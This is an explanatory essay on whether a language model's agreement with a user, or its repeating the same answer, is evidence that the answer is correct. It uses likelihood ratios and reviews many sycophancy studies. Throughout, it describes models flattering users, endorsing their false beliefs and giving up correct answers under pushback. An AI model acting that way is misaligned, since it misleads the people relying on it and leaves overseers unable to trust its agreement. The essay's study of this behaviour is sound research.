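# Agreement and self-consistency as evidence that a language model's claims are correct

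## What would make agreement or consistency evidence that a claim is correct?

People ask language models questions they cannot answer themselves, and then have to decide whether to believe the reply. If a question has an accepted answer, anyone can check the reply against it. Without an accepted answer, people tend to rely on whether the model agrees with them or gives the same answer when asked again. Either sign can be good evidence or worthless, depending mostly on how the model behaves when it is wrong.

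A homeowner who wants to open up her kitchen tells a chat model that she thinks the wall to the dining room is not load-bearing, since it runs parallel to the ceiling joists. The model agrees and repeats her reason. The next day, she starts a new conversation and asks in different words whether the wall holds anything up, without giving her own view. The model says it does not. Both answers feel like support for her claim. Walls that run parallel to the joists usually carry no load, but some do, and hers may be one of them.

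### Four things she could observe

In her first conversation, the model's answer matched her own view, which is agreement. She is the overseer, the person or system that questions, grades or supervises the model and that may be wrong. Her second conversation showed paraphrase consistency, meaning that the model gave the same answer when a question was reworded without changing its meaning. If she had asked the identical question in ten new conversations and got ten identical verdicts, that would have shown self-consistency.

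Logical consistency is different because it concerns the answers to several questions. Suppose she also asks whether the ceiling needs props while the wall comes out, and the model says yes, because the joists rest on the wall. That answer and the earlier one cannot both be true, even if the model gives each one every time it is asked.

Any one of the four can easily occur without the others. If a model agrees with whoever is typing, the homeowner will read that the wall carries nothing, and her builder, who suspects otherwise, will read that it carries the floor above. Both get perfect agreement, but the model has no stable answer. It also matters that the homeowner opened a new conversation, because in the old one the model's first answer is part of the text it is continuing, so repeating that answer is hardly an independent check.

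Agreement is hard to interpret even in simple arithmetic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) classifies short exchanges in which a user states a belief about an arithmetic problem and asks what the model believes. If the user believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model answers 6, the exchange counts as genuine agreement. If both say 5, the model is repeating an error, which would look like sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour what the user seems to believe or want over what is accurate. The model gives the user's answer in both exchanges, so telling them apart requires knowing the correct answer, which the homeowner doesn't have for her wall.

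### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how far an observation should move a reader's belief in a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is equally likely either way, so her belief should stay the same. For any other ratio, she converts her starting probability to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

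Suppose that before the second conversation she gives the model's answer a 60% chance of being right, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that right answers to questions of this kind survive rewording 95% of the time, and wrong answers 40% of the time. If the model's answer survives, the odds that it is right rise by a factor of 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. They are now about 3.6 to 1, a probability of about 78%, which is a real gain but not quite enough for her to act on.

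If wrong answers instead survive rewording 90% of the time, the ratio drops to 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and her 60% becomes about 61%. She sees the same thing on her screen in both cases.

It may be easier to follow in whole answers. Take 100 such questions, of which the model gets 60 right.

| | Wrong answers stable 40% of the time | Wrong answers stable 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 57 | 57 |
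| Stable and wrong | 16 | 36 |
| Chance that a stable answer is right | 78% | 61% |
| Chance that an unstable answer is right | 11% | 43% |

In both columns of the bottom row, the probability that an answer is correct moves further when the answer changes under rewording than when it stays the same. Right answers in this example nearly always stay the same, so a change is a bad sign. Most answers stay the same anyway, so consistency is weaker evidence. Rewording a question is therefore better at catching bad answers than at certifying good ones, at least with numbers like these.

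The same calculation works for agreement. It divides how often the model agrees with users who are right by how often it agrees with users who are wrong. A model that agrees with everybody has a ratio of exactly 1, so its agreement is no evidence that a user is right, however often users are right.

These percentages are made up for the example, but the second column is plausible. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that asking a model again did not correct its wrong answers.

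### Why there is no answer key matters

We need to know how often wrong answers are consistent, and measuring that requires questions with known answers. If the question at hand has no answer key, the rate has to come from other questions, and whether that is possible depends on why the key is missing.

Forecasts can be checked once their outcomes are known, so a prediction about next December's interest rates can be checked in January. A user can collect last year's forecasts, identify the ones the model repeated when the question was reworded, and count how many of those came true. Applying the result to new forecasts assumes that next year's questions resemble last year's. The user also has to make sure that the model did not learn last year's outcomes in training, since that would make it look better at forecasting than it is.

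The wall is a different case because the truth exists now and a structural engineer could find it, but the homeowner cannot. A manager with a thousand lines of code she can't read is in the same position, and so is a client with a contract under foreign law. Here the rates have to come from work that experts have already marked, which will tend to be work they can mark easily. If the model's mistakes are more stable on harder cases than on easy ones, the ratio from the marked work will be too high for the harder cases, and the overseer would have no way of noticing.

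People dispute whether any fact settles some questions, such as whether a promise to a friend still binds after the friend has died. The likelihood ratio depends on how often the model would give its answer if the claim were true and how often if it were false, and someone who thinks moral claims are neither true nor false will reject that comparison. Someone who believes in moral facts can estimate both rates, but she has no set of marked moral questions that her opponent would accept as a check on them. On a third view, a moral judgement is correct if it would survive full and careful reflection. Some kinds of consistency are then part of what being correct means, which makes it hard to separate evidence of correctness from correctness itself. On any of these views, ten identical replies from a chat model are good evidence about the model, but it is much less clear what they show about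 promises.

### Steady and wrong

Psychologists and social scientists faced this problem long before chat models, when they had to judge how good their tests were. The measurement theory they developed distinguishes reliability from validity. A measure is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, attributes poor reliability to random error and poor validity to systematic error.

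A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high will show 72 kg whenever a 70 kg man steps on it, at any time of day and in any room. Its readings are highly consistent, but averaging a hundred of them won't bring him any closer to his true weight, because averaging removes scatter and these readings have none.

Most of what the homeowner collected concerns reliability. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of these models, lists the standard kinds of reliability: stability over time, stability across different versions of a test, and agreement between different raters. Asking the same question twice corresponds to the first, and rewording it corresponds to the second. Her agreement with the model somewhat resembles the third, but raters are supposed to judge separately, and the model had read her verdict before giving its own.

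*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites the old rule that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable. An instrument that gives a different reading every time can't be tracking the man's weight. But a reliable measure can still be invalid. This is roughly what the bottom row of the table shows, where inconsistency counts against a claim but consistency doesn't settle whether it is correct.

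Checking for logical consistency can reveal errors that repetition can't. Suppose the man, who reads 72 kg on his scale, weighs a 10 kg bag of flour and gets 12. When he steps on the scale holding the bag, it reads 82, but 72 and 12 make 84. He now knows, without a reference weight, that the three readings can't all be right. If he assumes the error is constant, he can even work out that it is 2 kg. But the same check would miss the error if the scale instead read 3% heavy. It would show 72.1 kg for the man, 10.3 for the bag and 82.4 for both together, which add up even though all three are wrong.

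Some checks cannot be relied on to fail when a claim is wrong. Ludwig Wittgenstein gives an example in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, where someone unsure when a train leaves checks his memory by recalling how the timetable page looked. Wittgenstein objects that if nobody can test the remembered page for correctness, it cannot confirm the remembered time. He writes that justification "consists in appealing to something independent", and compares the check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true.

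All the copies of the newspaper come off one press, so the second copy will carry the same report whether it is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the man gains no evidence by buying another copy. Wittgenstein used the example to make a larger point, which this argument about evidence doesn't depend on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* warns that readers often mistake the passage for a complaint about fallible memory, when his question was whether, in the case of a language only one person could understand, there had ever been anything definite to remember.

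Asking a model the same question again has a modest use because it can expose accidental errors in a single reply, just as a second copy of a newspaper can show whether a smudge on the first turned a 3 into an 8. To test the report itself, a reader needs a different newspaper whose reporter did not copy the first one.

### Why a model repeats itself

Some of a model's behaviour varies by chance from one answer to the next, and some recurs in every answer. How much falls into each group depends partly on how the model produces an answer. A chat model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a procedure called the decoder picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw. The new token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

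*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service program with four possible next moves: looking up the order (score 2.5), passing the case to a human (1.35), asking for clarification (1.0) and refusing the request (−1.0). The probability of a move with score z is exp(z/T), divided by the sum of the same expression over all four moves. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the program chooses lower-scoring moves. With the same scores, the program looks up the order 64% of the time at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2.

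Self-consistency therefore depends on the sampling temperature. With the probabilities above, five separate draws all land on the top move about half the time at temperature 0.5, one time in ten at temperature 1, and one time in fifty at temperature 2. Lowering the temperature makes the program look far more sure without telling us anything new about the order. As the temperature approaches zero, the decoder takes the top-scoring token every time. The model then repeats its right and wrong answers equally reliably, so the likelihood ratio of a repeat is 1.

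*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes output at temperature zero as deterministic only in theory. Hydari and Iqbal point out that how a server batches requests, or small numerical differences between computations, can slightly change the probabilities before any sampling takes place. Users also can't always set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026. Someone who counts repeated answers on such a system may not know what temperature produced them.

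Even at a sensible temperature, repeated sampling can only reveal doubt that is present in the model's probabilities. If the model learned a popular misconception and gives it 95% of the probability, about 95% of the samples will state it. A wrong answer that the model repeats across samples is called a self-consistent error. Rewording the question tests the answer a little further because it changes the probabilities themselves, so an answer that depended on one particular phrasing may change. A misconception that appeared in the training data in hundreds of different phrasings probably won't change.

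### Why a model agrees

Training on human preferences is a separate source of agreement. After a model has learned from text, its makers commonly train it further using reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters pick the better of two replies to the same message. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks and scores replies accordingly. Training then adjusts the chat model to produce replies with higher scores.

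Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically what happens if raters slightly prefer replies that agree with the user. In the standard setup, the difference between two replies' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Ideal training then multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(β × score), where β measures how strongly training favors high-scoring replies.

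Suppose raters prefer a reply that endorses a user's false belief to one that corrects it 60% of the time, a mild preference with odds of 1.5 to 1. For simplicity, assume also that all endorsing replies get one score and all correcting replies get another. Training then multiplies the model's odds of endorsing the error by 1.5 to the power of β. With the same rater bias, a model that used to side with mistaken users 40% of the time will do so 50% of the time at β = 1 and 84% of the time at β = 5.

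Agreeing with more users who are wrong lowers the likelihood ratio. If a model agrees with 95% of users who are right and 40% of users who are wrong, its agreement raises a 60% belief to 78%, just as stability did. Once the model agrees with 84% of users who are wrong, its agreement raises the belief to only about 64%, even if it now agrees with every user who is right.

Training does not always increase a model's agreement with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues note that if the original model almost never endorses the belief, training has almost nothing to amplify. Raters may also favour the correction. To measure how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken hint or challenge, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies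 scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring reply from ever larger batches produced more agreement with the error, and on the remaining prompts it produced less. The same procedure can therefore make a model's agreement more informative about one question and less informative about another, and the user cannot tell which kind she has asked. The share of prompts that favour agreement could be different in real training, where the mix of replies may differ, because the researchers instructed the model to write both agreeing and correcting replies.

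Shapira and colleagues offer two guesses about why raters would prefer agreeable replies. Agreeable replies may feel kinder, or the rater may share the user's false belief and so see the correction as a mistake. If the second guess is right, the bias should be worst where the person who wrote the message also grades the replies. The researchers present this as a conjecture and did not test it.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) mentions the episode in its survey of the problem.

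A model can learn to agree with wrong answers even without biased raters. In one experiment, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) follows earlier work by Azarbal and colleagues and trains a model on problems about greatest common divisors. In every training example, the user proposes a correct answer and the model confirms it. The trained model also confirmed users' wrong answers. Someone who tested that model only on problems she had solved correctly would see it agree with her and be right every time, but she wouldn't learn how often it agrees with people who are wrong.

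## What does it show when a model agrees with its questioner?

Suppose the homeowner's model agrees with 95% of its users' true claims and 60% of their false ones. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. If she was 60% sure that the wall carries no load before asking, her confidence should rise to about 70% when the model agrees.

Disagreement from a model that agrees too easily can still be strong evidence. This model contradicts 5% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so a contradiction is eight times as likely if she is wrong. A contradiction would have lowered her confidence from 60% to about 16%, a much larger change than the model's agreement produced.

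Now suppose she had kept her view to herself and asked what the wall does. If the model answers "nothing" in 80% of the cases where that is true and in 10% of the cases where it is false, the ratio is 8, and the same answer raises her confidence from 60% to 92%. The model gives the true answer less often than when she states her view (80% against 95%), but a match is stronger evidence, with a ratio five times as high, because she would rarely get one if she were wrong.

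### Three ways to ask

The simplest remedy is to ask in a new conversation, before giving a view. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) includes a comment from a user who prefers to ask for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than whether banana is an allergen, so that the model cannot predict which answer the user wants.

A yes-or-no question names one of the possible answers, so it can suggest a preference even when the questioner doesn't state one. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave 106 models twenty everyday choices between two defensible options, such as two names for a cat, and asked about each option separately. The models said yes 48% of the time on average when asked whether an option was the better choice, but 71% of the time when the wording was "Should I go with Luna?" These figures average over both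 options, so under the second wording the yes rates for the two options add up to 142%, and many models must have approved of both. That is reasonable if either name would do, but someone who asked only about Luna would take the yes as a preference for Luna. An open question, such as which name to choose, would work better.

Her second remedy is to open another conversation and claim the opposite, that the wall is load-bearing. This means lying, which matters less with a chat model than with her builder. The model will contradict her 40% of the time if the claim is false and the wall carries nothing, but only 5% of the time if the claim is true. A reply of "nothing" against her stated view therefore has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.05, which is again 8.

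The third remedy is to compare the answers from the two conversations. If the model treats both views of the wall alike and never contradicts her in both conversations, the rates above determine how often each pair of answers occurs.

| What the model does across the two conversations | If the wall carries nothing | If it carries a load | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "nothing" both times | 40% | 5% | 8 |
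| Answers "load-bearing" both times | 5% | 40% | 1/8 |
| Takes her side both times | 55% | 55% | 1 |

The first and last rows show why her original conversation was such weak evidence. The model agrees with 95% of true claims, independently in 40% of cases and by following the user in the other 55%. It agrees with 60% of false claims, independently in 5% of cases and by following the user in the same 55%. She cannot distinguish these two kinds of agreement with one conversation, but she can with two. More than half the time, she will learn that the model was following her and that her belief should stay at 60%.

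A questioner can test whether her opinion is influencing the model without knowing the correct answer. If she reverses only her stated opinion and the model's verdict changes, her opinion is probably the cause. Repeating the test a few times would show whether the change was due to chance. Researchers measure sycophancy in much the same way, but they usually use a neutral question instead of one stating the opposite opinion.

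### When the user states a view

In the best-known early experiments, Sharma and colleagues tested major assistants on four open-ended tasks (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). According to the summary in *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025), the assistants biased their feedback towards the user, changed their answers when challenged, conformed to stated opinions and copied users' mistakes, and Sharma and colleagues linked this behaviour to training on human approval.

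Those assistants are long out of date, and the rates have changed a lot since. Celebi and colleagues asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, once on their own and once with a confident claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician who was sure the answer was B. The expert's answer was always wrong. GPT-4, first released in 2023, gave the expert's answer 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave the expert's answer 4% of the time.

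The experiment included no true claims, so these figures give only the denominator of a likelihood ratio, which is how often each model agrees with false claims. No model can agree with more than 100% of true claims, so the ratio for GPT-4's agreement on these questions was at most 1 / 0.80, or 1.25. GPT-5's could be as high as 25.

Users should be cautious about applying the figure of 25 to their own questions. In the experiment, a program picked the wrong options by a fixed random rule, whereas people tend to make common mistakes that appear in a model's training data and that the model may share. Sycophancy also depends heavily on the question. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) compares how much it varies across medical questions and across models. When the user's view accompanies the question, a question one standard deviation more prone to sycophancy than average has about 67 times the odds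 of producing it. For a model one standard deviation more sycophantic than average, the odds are about 3 times as high. Questions on epidemiology and risk factors produced sycophancy 16.6% of the time, against 1.8% to 5.5% in the other categories. A model's low average rate of sycophancy is therefore weak evidence about how it will respond to a particular question.

Reversing the question is especially useful when people ask chat models about their quarrels, which, unlike multiple-choice exams, have no answer key. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers had been judged not in the wrong. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the other party's side, which gave 1,591 pairs. The researchers showed both versions to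 eleven models and allowed them to answer only that the writer was or was not in the wrong.

If a model clears the writer in both versions, its verdict mainly reflects who told the story, not whether that person did anything wrong. On average, the models did this in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the worst, a small Llama model. These pairs belong in the bottom row of the table above.

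The scoring doesn't require knowing which party was at fault, only assuming that one of them was. That assumption can be wrong, because in some quarrels nobody behaves badly. The forum has a separate verdict for these, which the models could not give, so a model that judged both parties blameless could be wrongly scored as sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues guard against this by using posts on which readers had taken a clear side, which means the method still relies on readers' judgement to select the conflicts. GPT-4o's retelling may also have softened what the second party did. And a model could get a perfect score by blaming everybody, so a low rate of sycophancy is not by itself a sign of good judgement.

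Some models also look more independent in their two-word verdicts than they are in conversation. When GPT-5 could reply freely, it accepted the writer's framing of the conflict in both versions of 81% of pairs. Accepting both framings is less serious than clearing both parties of blame, but a reader may not notice the difference.

People are often advised to describe a quarrel as if it had happened to someone else. Cheng and colleagues tested this by rewriting the posts in the third person. GPT-4o then comforted both sides in 29% of pairs, down from 69%, but it still cleared both in 35%, only slightly down from 40%. The verdicts of one of the Llama models did not improve at all. Perhaps the verdicts changed so little because the story still came from one party, who chose what to include.

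Newer models still agree more often when the questioner states a view first. Parikh tested 106 models, including several released in the weeks before October 2026. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better of two cat names raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh asked about both names, so any preference a model had for one of them cancels out.

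Yet many of the same models agree less often when a user plainly asks for confirmation than when the question is neutral. GPT-5.6-Luna (an OpenAI model whose name coincidentally matches the cat's) agreed 28 points less often when asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when asked the neutral question, but 48 points more often when the user had already settled on the name. Nearly every model agreed more often with a tentative "maybe?" than with "right?". Parikh doubts that this is good judgement, because a model that discounted leading questions would discount all of them. His evidence concerns matters of taste and personal choices, so it shows that a user's phrasing changes the answers, but not that it makes them worse. It does suggest that users cannot avoid this influence by sounding less sure.

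### When the user pushes back

A user can also push back after the model answers, by doubting or contradicting it. Many people treat this as a test and trust the answer more if the model doesn't change it.

In *SycEval*, an early large study, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2024 about 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions, then argued against whatever the models had answered. The models changed to a right answer in 43.52% of cases and to a wrong one in 14.66% of cases, for a total of 58.19%. About three-quarters of the changes were improvements, which makes pushback look rather useful.

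The experiment's design explains much of this. The rebuttal supported the correct answer when the model had been wrong and a wrong answer when it had been right. Real users who doubt a wrong answer often have a different wrong answer in mind, which never happened in the experiment. The average also hides a difference between subjects. Based on totals calculated from the counts that Fanous and colleagues report, about 90% of the changes in algebra led to the right answer. In medicine only 52% did, even though the rebuttal supplied the correct answer whenever the model had been wrong. Algebra may be easier to recheck once someone has suggested the right answer.

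A model might adopt a questioner's view because it has a tendency to agree with users, or because it was uncertain of its original answer. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes with a method they call MUSE. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and six open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using ten-option questions about medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business.

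The researchers first measured how unsure each model was. Each open model answered every question 100 times at a temperature of 1. GPT-5.4 answered 300 questions from each subject, 50 times each. They then computed the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of samples that picked each option. Entropy measures in bits how widely the answers spread. It is 0 if all the samples agree, 1 for an even split between two options, and about 0.47 for a 90/10 split.

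Next came the pressure. The researchers cut the question down to four options, the correct one and three wrong ones drawn at random. The model chose. They then offered it a fifth option, also random and also wrong, with a neutral request to consider this alternative and make a final decision between the two. These are the percentages of cases in which it switched:

| Subject | Average of seven models, samples unanimous | Average of seven models, samples split | GPT-5.4, samples unanimous | GPT-5.4, samples split |
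|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 29.0 | 39.6 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 24.5 | 35.1 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Economics | 10.1 | 37.6 | 5.5 | 21.9 |
| Business | 16.2 | 29.9 | 13.9 | 29.9 |

Models usually switched answers more often when their samples had disagreed, and sometimes the difference was large. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7% of the economics questions where its samples had been unanimous and on 77% of the rest. In a few cases there was no difference. Olmo 3.1 32B switched on just under 5% of business questions whether or not its samples had been unanimous. On diagnosis, the average model switched on more than a quarter of the questions even where its samples had been unanimous.

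Two further experiments varied which option the user suggested and how the user presented it. The model switched more often when the suggested option was one of the wrong answers it had often picked itself. It also generally switched more often when the user claimed to believe the suggestion, and more often still when the suggestion came from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists.

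Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model switches its answer after giving the same one in every sample. This seems too strong for their main result, where the prompt did not express any opinion. A model that receives a new option and an instruction to re-evaluate might reasonably infer that something was wrong with the old one, or it might be sensitive to the last thing in the prompt. Unanimous samples also do not prove that the model was certain. If a rival answer had a 6% chance of appearing in each sample, it would be absent from about one in twenty sets of 50 samples. The researchers did not compare their models with versions from before training on instructions and approval, so they cannot say how much of the switching that training caused.

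A more important limitation for someone judging an answer is that MUSE counts switches whether or not the first answer was right. Every switch ended on a wrong option, but some also started from one. We therefore can't use the switch rates to compare how often models keep right and wrong answers under pressure, and a likelihood ratio requires that comparison.

Whether a model agrees with an answer seems to depend partly on how the conversation presents it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) collected pairs of conflicting answers to the same question, one from the model being tested and one from another model. The tested model's answer was correct in about half the pairs. Sometimes they presented the other model's answer as a user's follow-up, and sometimes they put both answers side by side and asked which was more accurate. The tested models endorsed the other answer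 more often when it came as a follow-up. Someone who disagrees with a model can therefore open a new conversation, paste in both answers without saying whose they are, and ask which is better supported.

### Opinion and doubt inside the model

In a September study, *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked inside three small open models. They found that "I believe the answer is B" and "Are you sure?" do not simply put different amounts of pressure on the same weakness.

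A language model passes its prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that copy information from one word's position to another's. The model produces its answer from the information collected at the last word's position. To find out which heads carry an opinion from the prompt to the answer, the researchers ran a model on a question it answered correctly, then on the same question with a wrong opinion added, which made it agree with that opinion. They replaced one head's output in the second run with its output from the first. If the right answer came back, that head had been helping to carry the opinion.

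In the Llama model, which has 32 layers, the answer took shape from layer 17 onwards (counting from zero). The user's opinion already had an effect around layer 12, through a small set of earlier heads. Switching these heads off removed most of the sycophantic agreement and reduced accuracy on plain questions only slightly. Llama was also tested with the user proposing a different answer in a second turn, and with the user only describing the answer, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. In each case, eight of the ten most influential heads were the same as before. In the other two models, the opinion's effect was spread over more heads.

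The overlap fell to four in ten when the user said that the answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure, but proposed no other answer. Several of the heads that mattered only in this case held information about the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer, which fits with the user having given them no rival answer to carry.

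If the finding extends to larger models, which nobody has tested, resistance to one kind of pressure would be poor evidence of resistance to the other. A company could stop its model from echoing users' stated opinions and leave it just as likely to abandon a good answer when a user shows disapproval. The study included only questions that the model answered correctly before giving in, so it explains how the model gives in but doesn't measure how often.

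### Is giving way always a fault?

We think well of people who change their minds when someone who knows better disagrees with them. Similarly, when a doctor tells an unsure model that the diagnosis is something else, the model has received evidence, so calling its change of answer sycophancy seems unfair. Guo and colleagues take this view, and suggest that a model assisting a physician should change its answer more readily than one advising patients.

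This is a sound defence of the model. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right 70% of the time, a doctor is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the doctor is right are (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.7), or nearly 4 to 1. A model with this information should give the doctor's answer every time.

But the doctor learns nothing from the model's agreement, because the model agrees with her whether she is right or wrong. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and if she treats it as a second opinion, she counts the same evidence twice. If she had asked before saying what she thought, a match would have raised her confidence from 90% to about 95%, and a mismatch would have lowered it to 79%, which might be enough to make her order another test. So reasonable deference and flattery can leave the user equally uninformed.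 The same problem arises when she gets the model to agree step by step through a chain of leading questions.

A user's claim to be a doctor is also usually unverified. Anyone can type that they are a doctor, as in PARROT's prompts, or that a doctor has just reviewed the question, as in some of MUSE's prompts.

*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, counts a reversal as sycophantic if it follows pressure "without new reasons". That seems a fair standard for judging a model's behavior, but it is less useful for judging whether the model's answer is correct, since bad reasons also persuade models. Kim and Khashabi found that models accepted a challenge more often if it came with detailed reasoning, even when the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion. *SycEval* tested four kinds of rebuttal, including one that quoted sources made up by a small Llama model. That kind moved the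 most answers from right to wrong and the fewest from wrong to right.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, that sycophancy is not clearly defined. They reviewed the experiments and found five main ways of measuring it, including giving the user a made-up biography, asking "Are you sure?", and putting misleading words into a question. None of the studies they reviewed tested whether people perceive the replies as flattering, though "sycophancy" implies an effort to please someone. They point out that some of the tests do not differ from ordinary tests of whether a model is robust to changes in its prompt. They recommend plainer terms such as "agreeableness bias" when human perceptions are not involved.

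The homeowner needs to know how often the model endorses true claims and how often it endorses false ones. Its motive hardly matters to her, because those rates would be the same whether it was flattering her, deferring to her or merely repeating a word from her prompt. But the loose use of the term "sycophancy" makes published rates hard to apply from one situation to another. In *SycEval*, Gemini gave way the most and ChatGPT the least, while Cheng and colleagues note that their ranking is the reverse. A Claude model tied for the best score in their test of moral conflicts, but two later Claude models were the quickest of ten models to back down on a set of diagnostic cases in the medical study described next. Differences in model versions may explain part of this, but the tests also ask for quite different things, so a user can't rely on any single sycophancy score to judge how much a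 model's agreement should count on her question.

### What a change of answer shows, and what a refusal shows

To interpret a model's response to a challenge, we need to know how often models keep right answers when challenged and how often they keep wrong ones. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 1,000 questions about medical research. Each question came with an abstract, and the correct answer was yes, no or maybe. A simulated user then pushed back four times, first expressing mild confusion, then restating her doubt, then bringing up a personal experience, and finally questioning whether an AI could be trusted on the subject.

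Few answers survived all four rounds. GPT-5 gave up 88.4% of its correct answers. It gave up only 68.4% of its wrong ones, so the wrong answers proved tougher. Since 70.9% of its first answers were correct, we can work out what survival meant, and the published figures allow the same for two other models:

| | First answers that were right | Right among those that survived | Right among those it gave up |
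|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 62% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 47% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 12% | 43% |

GPT-5's answers were right 71% of the time before anyone objected, but the answers it kept to the end were right less than half the time. A user therefore had reason to trust an answer less when GPT-5 kept it. The effect was far worse for GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only one of the ten models that kept a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones, and even then, its keeping an answer was only weak evidence that the answer was right.

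Kim and colleagues interpret this as the model being more confident when it is wrong, but some of it may have a more ordinary explanation. They noticed that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it, and it is hard to argue anyone out of "maybe". If many of those answers were wrong because the abstract supported a yes or a no, then wrong answers would survive for reasons largely unrelated to confidence. The researchers also used another model, o4-mini, both to write the objections and to decide whether an answer had changed. On the diagnostic cases, a different judge found fewer changes. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, and they may not hold for the models of late 2026. Still, surviving a challenge was evidence against an answer in this study, so we can't assume it is evidence that an answer is correct.

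It is also easy to make a model refuse to change its answer. One of the baseline instructions in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) is not to change an answer merely because the user objects. A model that follows this instruction will keep its wrong answers as well as its right ones. As more developers add such instructions to their products, or train for the same result, users will find that models stick to their answers more often, but this won't mean that the answers have improved.

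When a model changes its answer because a user expresses doubt without giving a reason, the change shows that the answer depended on the user's attitude. It is poor evidence that the first answer was wrong, since three-quarters of the answers GPT-5 abandoned in the medical conversations had been right. It is also poor evidence that the new answer is right, because the model was responding to the user's dissatisfaction. If the user argued for a particular alternative, the new answer may well be right, but mainly because the user was. That is why pushing back looked so effective in algebra, where the user had the correct solution whenever the model was wrong.

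Any fact that comes up in the conversation can help the homeowner. Suppose she asks whether the model is sure, and its answer changes to say that the wall might be load-bearing. The change alone should barely affect her view. But if the new answer adds that a wall on the floor above may be resting on this one, she can go upstairs and check.

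## How well does a stable answer across samples and paraphrases predict a correct one?

Instead of arguing, the homeowner can ask her question many times, each time in a new conversation and without giving her view. Any variation in the answers then comes from the model or from her wording. To use the replies, she needs a measure of how stable the answer is and some idea of how often answers that stable are correct.

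### Three ways to score stability

The simplest measure of agreement is the majority share, the percentage of samples that give the most common answer. It comes from a method for improving answers that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) described in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models reason through each problem 40 times and kept only the most common final answer. PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, solved 56.5% of the grade-school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark with one attempt at each, and 74.4% by majority vote. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

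Wang and colleagues relied on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, however different, end at the same answer, while faulty ones tend to end at different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that if this holds, a vote can find the right answer even when most samples are wrong. If 30% of the samples are right and the other 70% divide evenly among ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 7% and the right answer wins. But if 40% of the samples give the same wrong answer, that answer wins, and taking more samples makes this outcome more certain.

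Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers or option letters, but harder to count when they are sentences, because two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Their score, semantic entropy, is the measure of spread that Guo and colleagues used, calculated over these groups.

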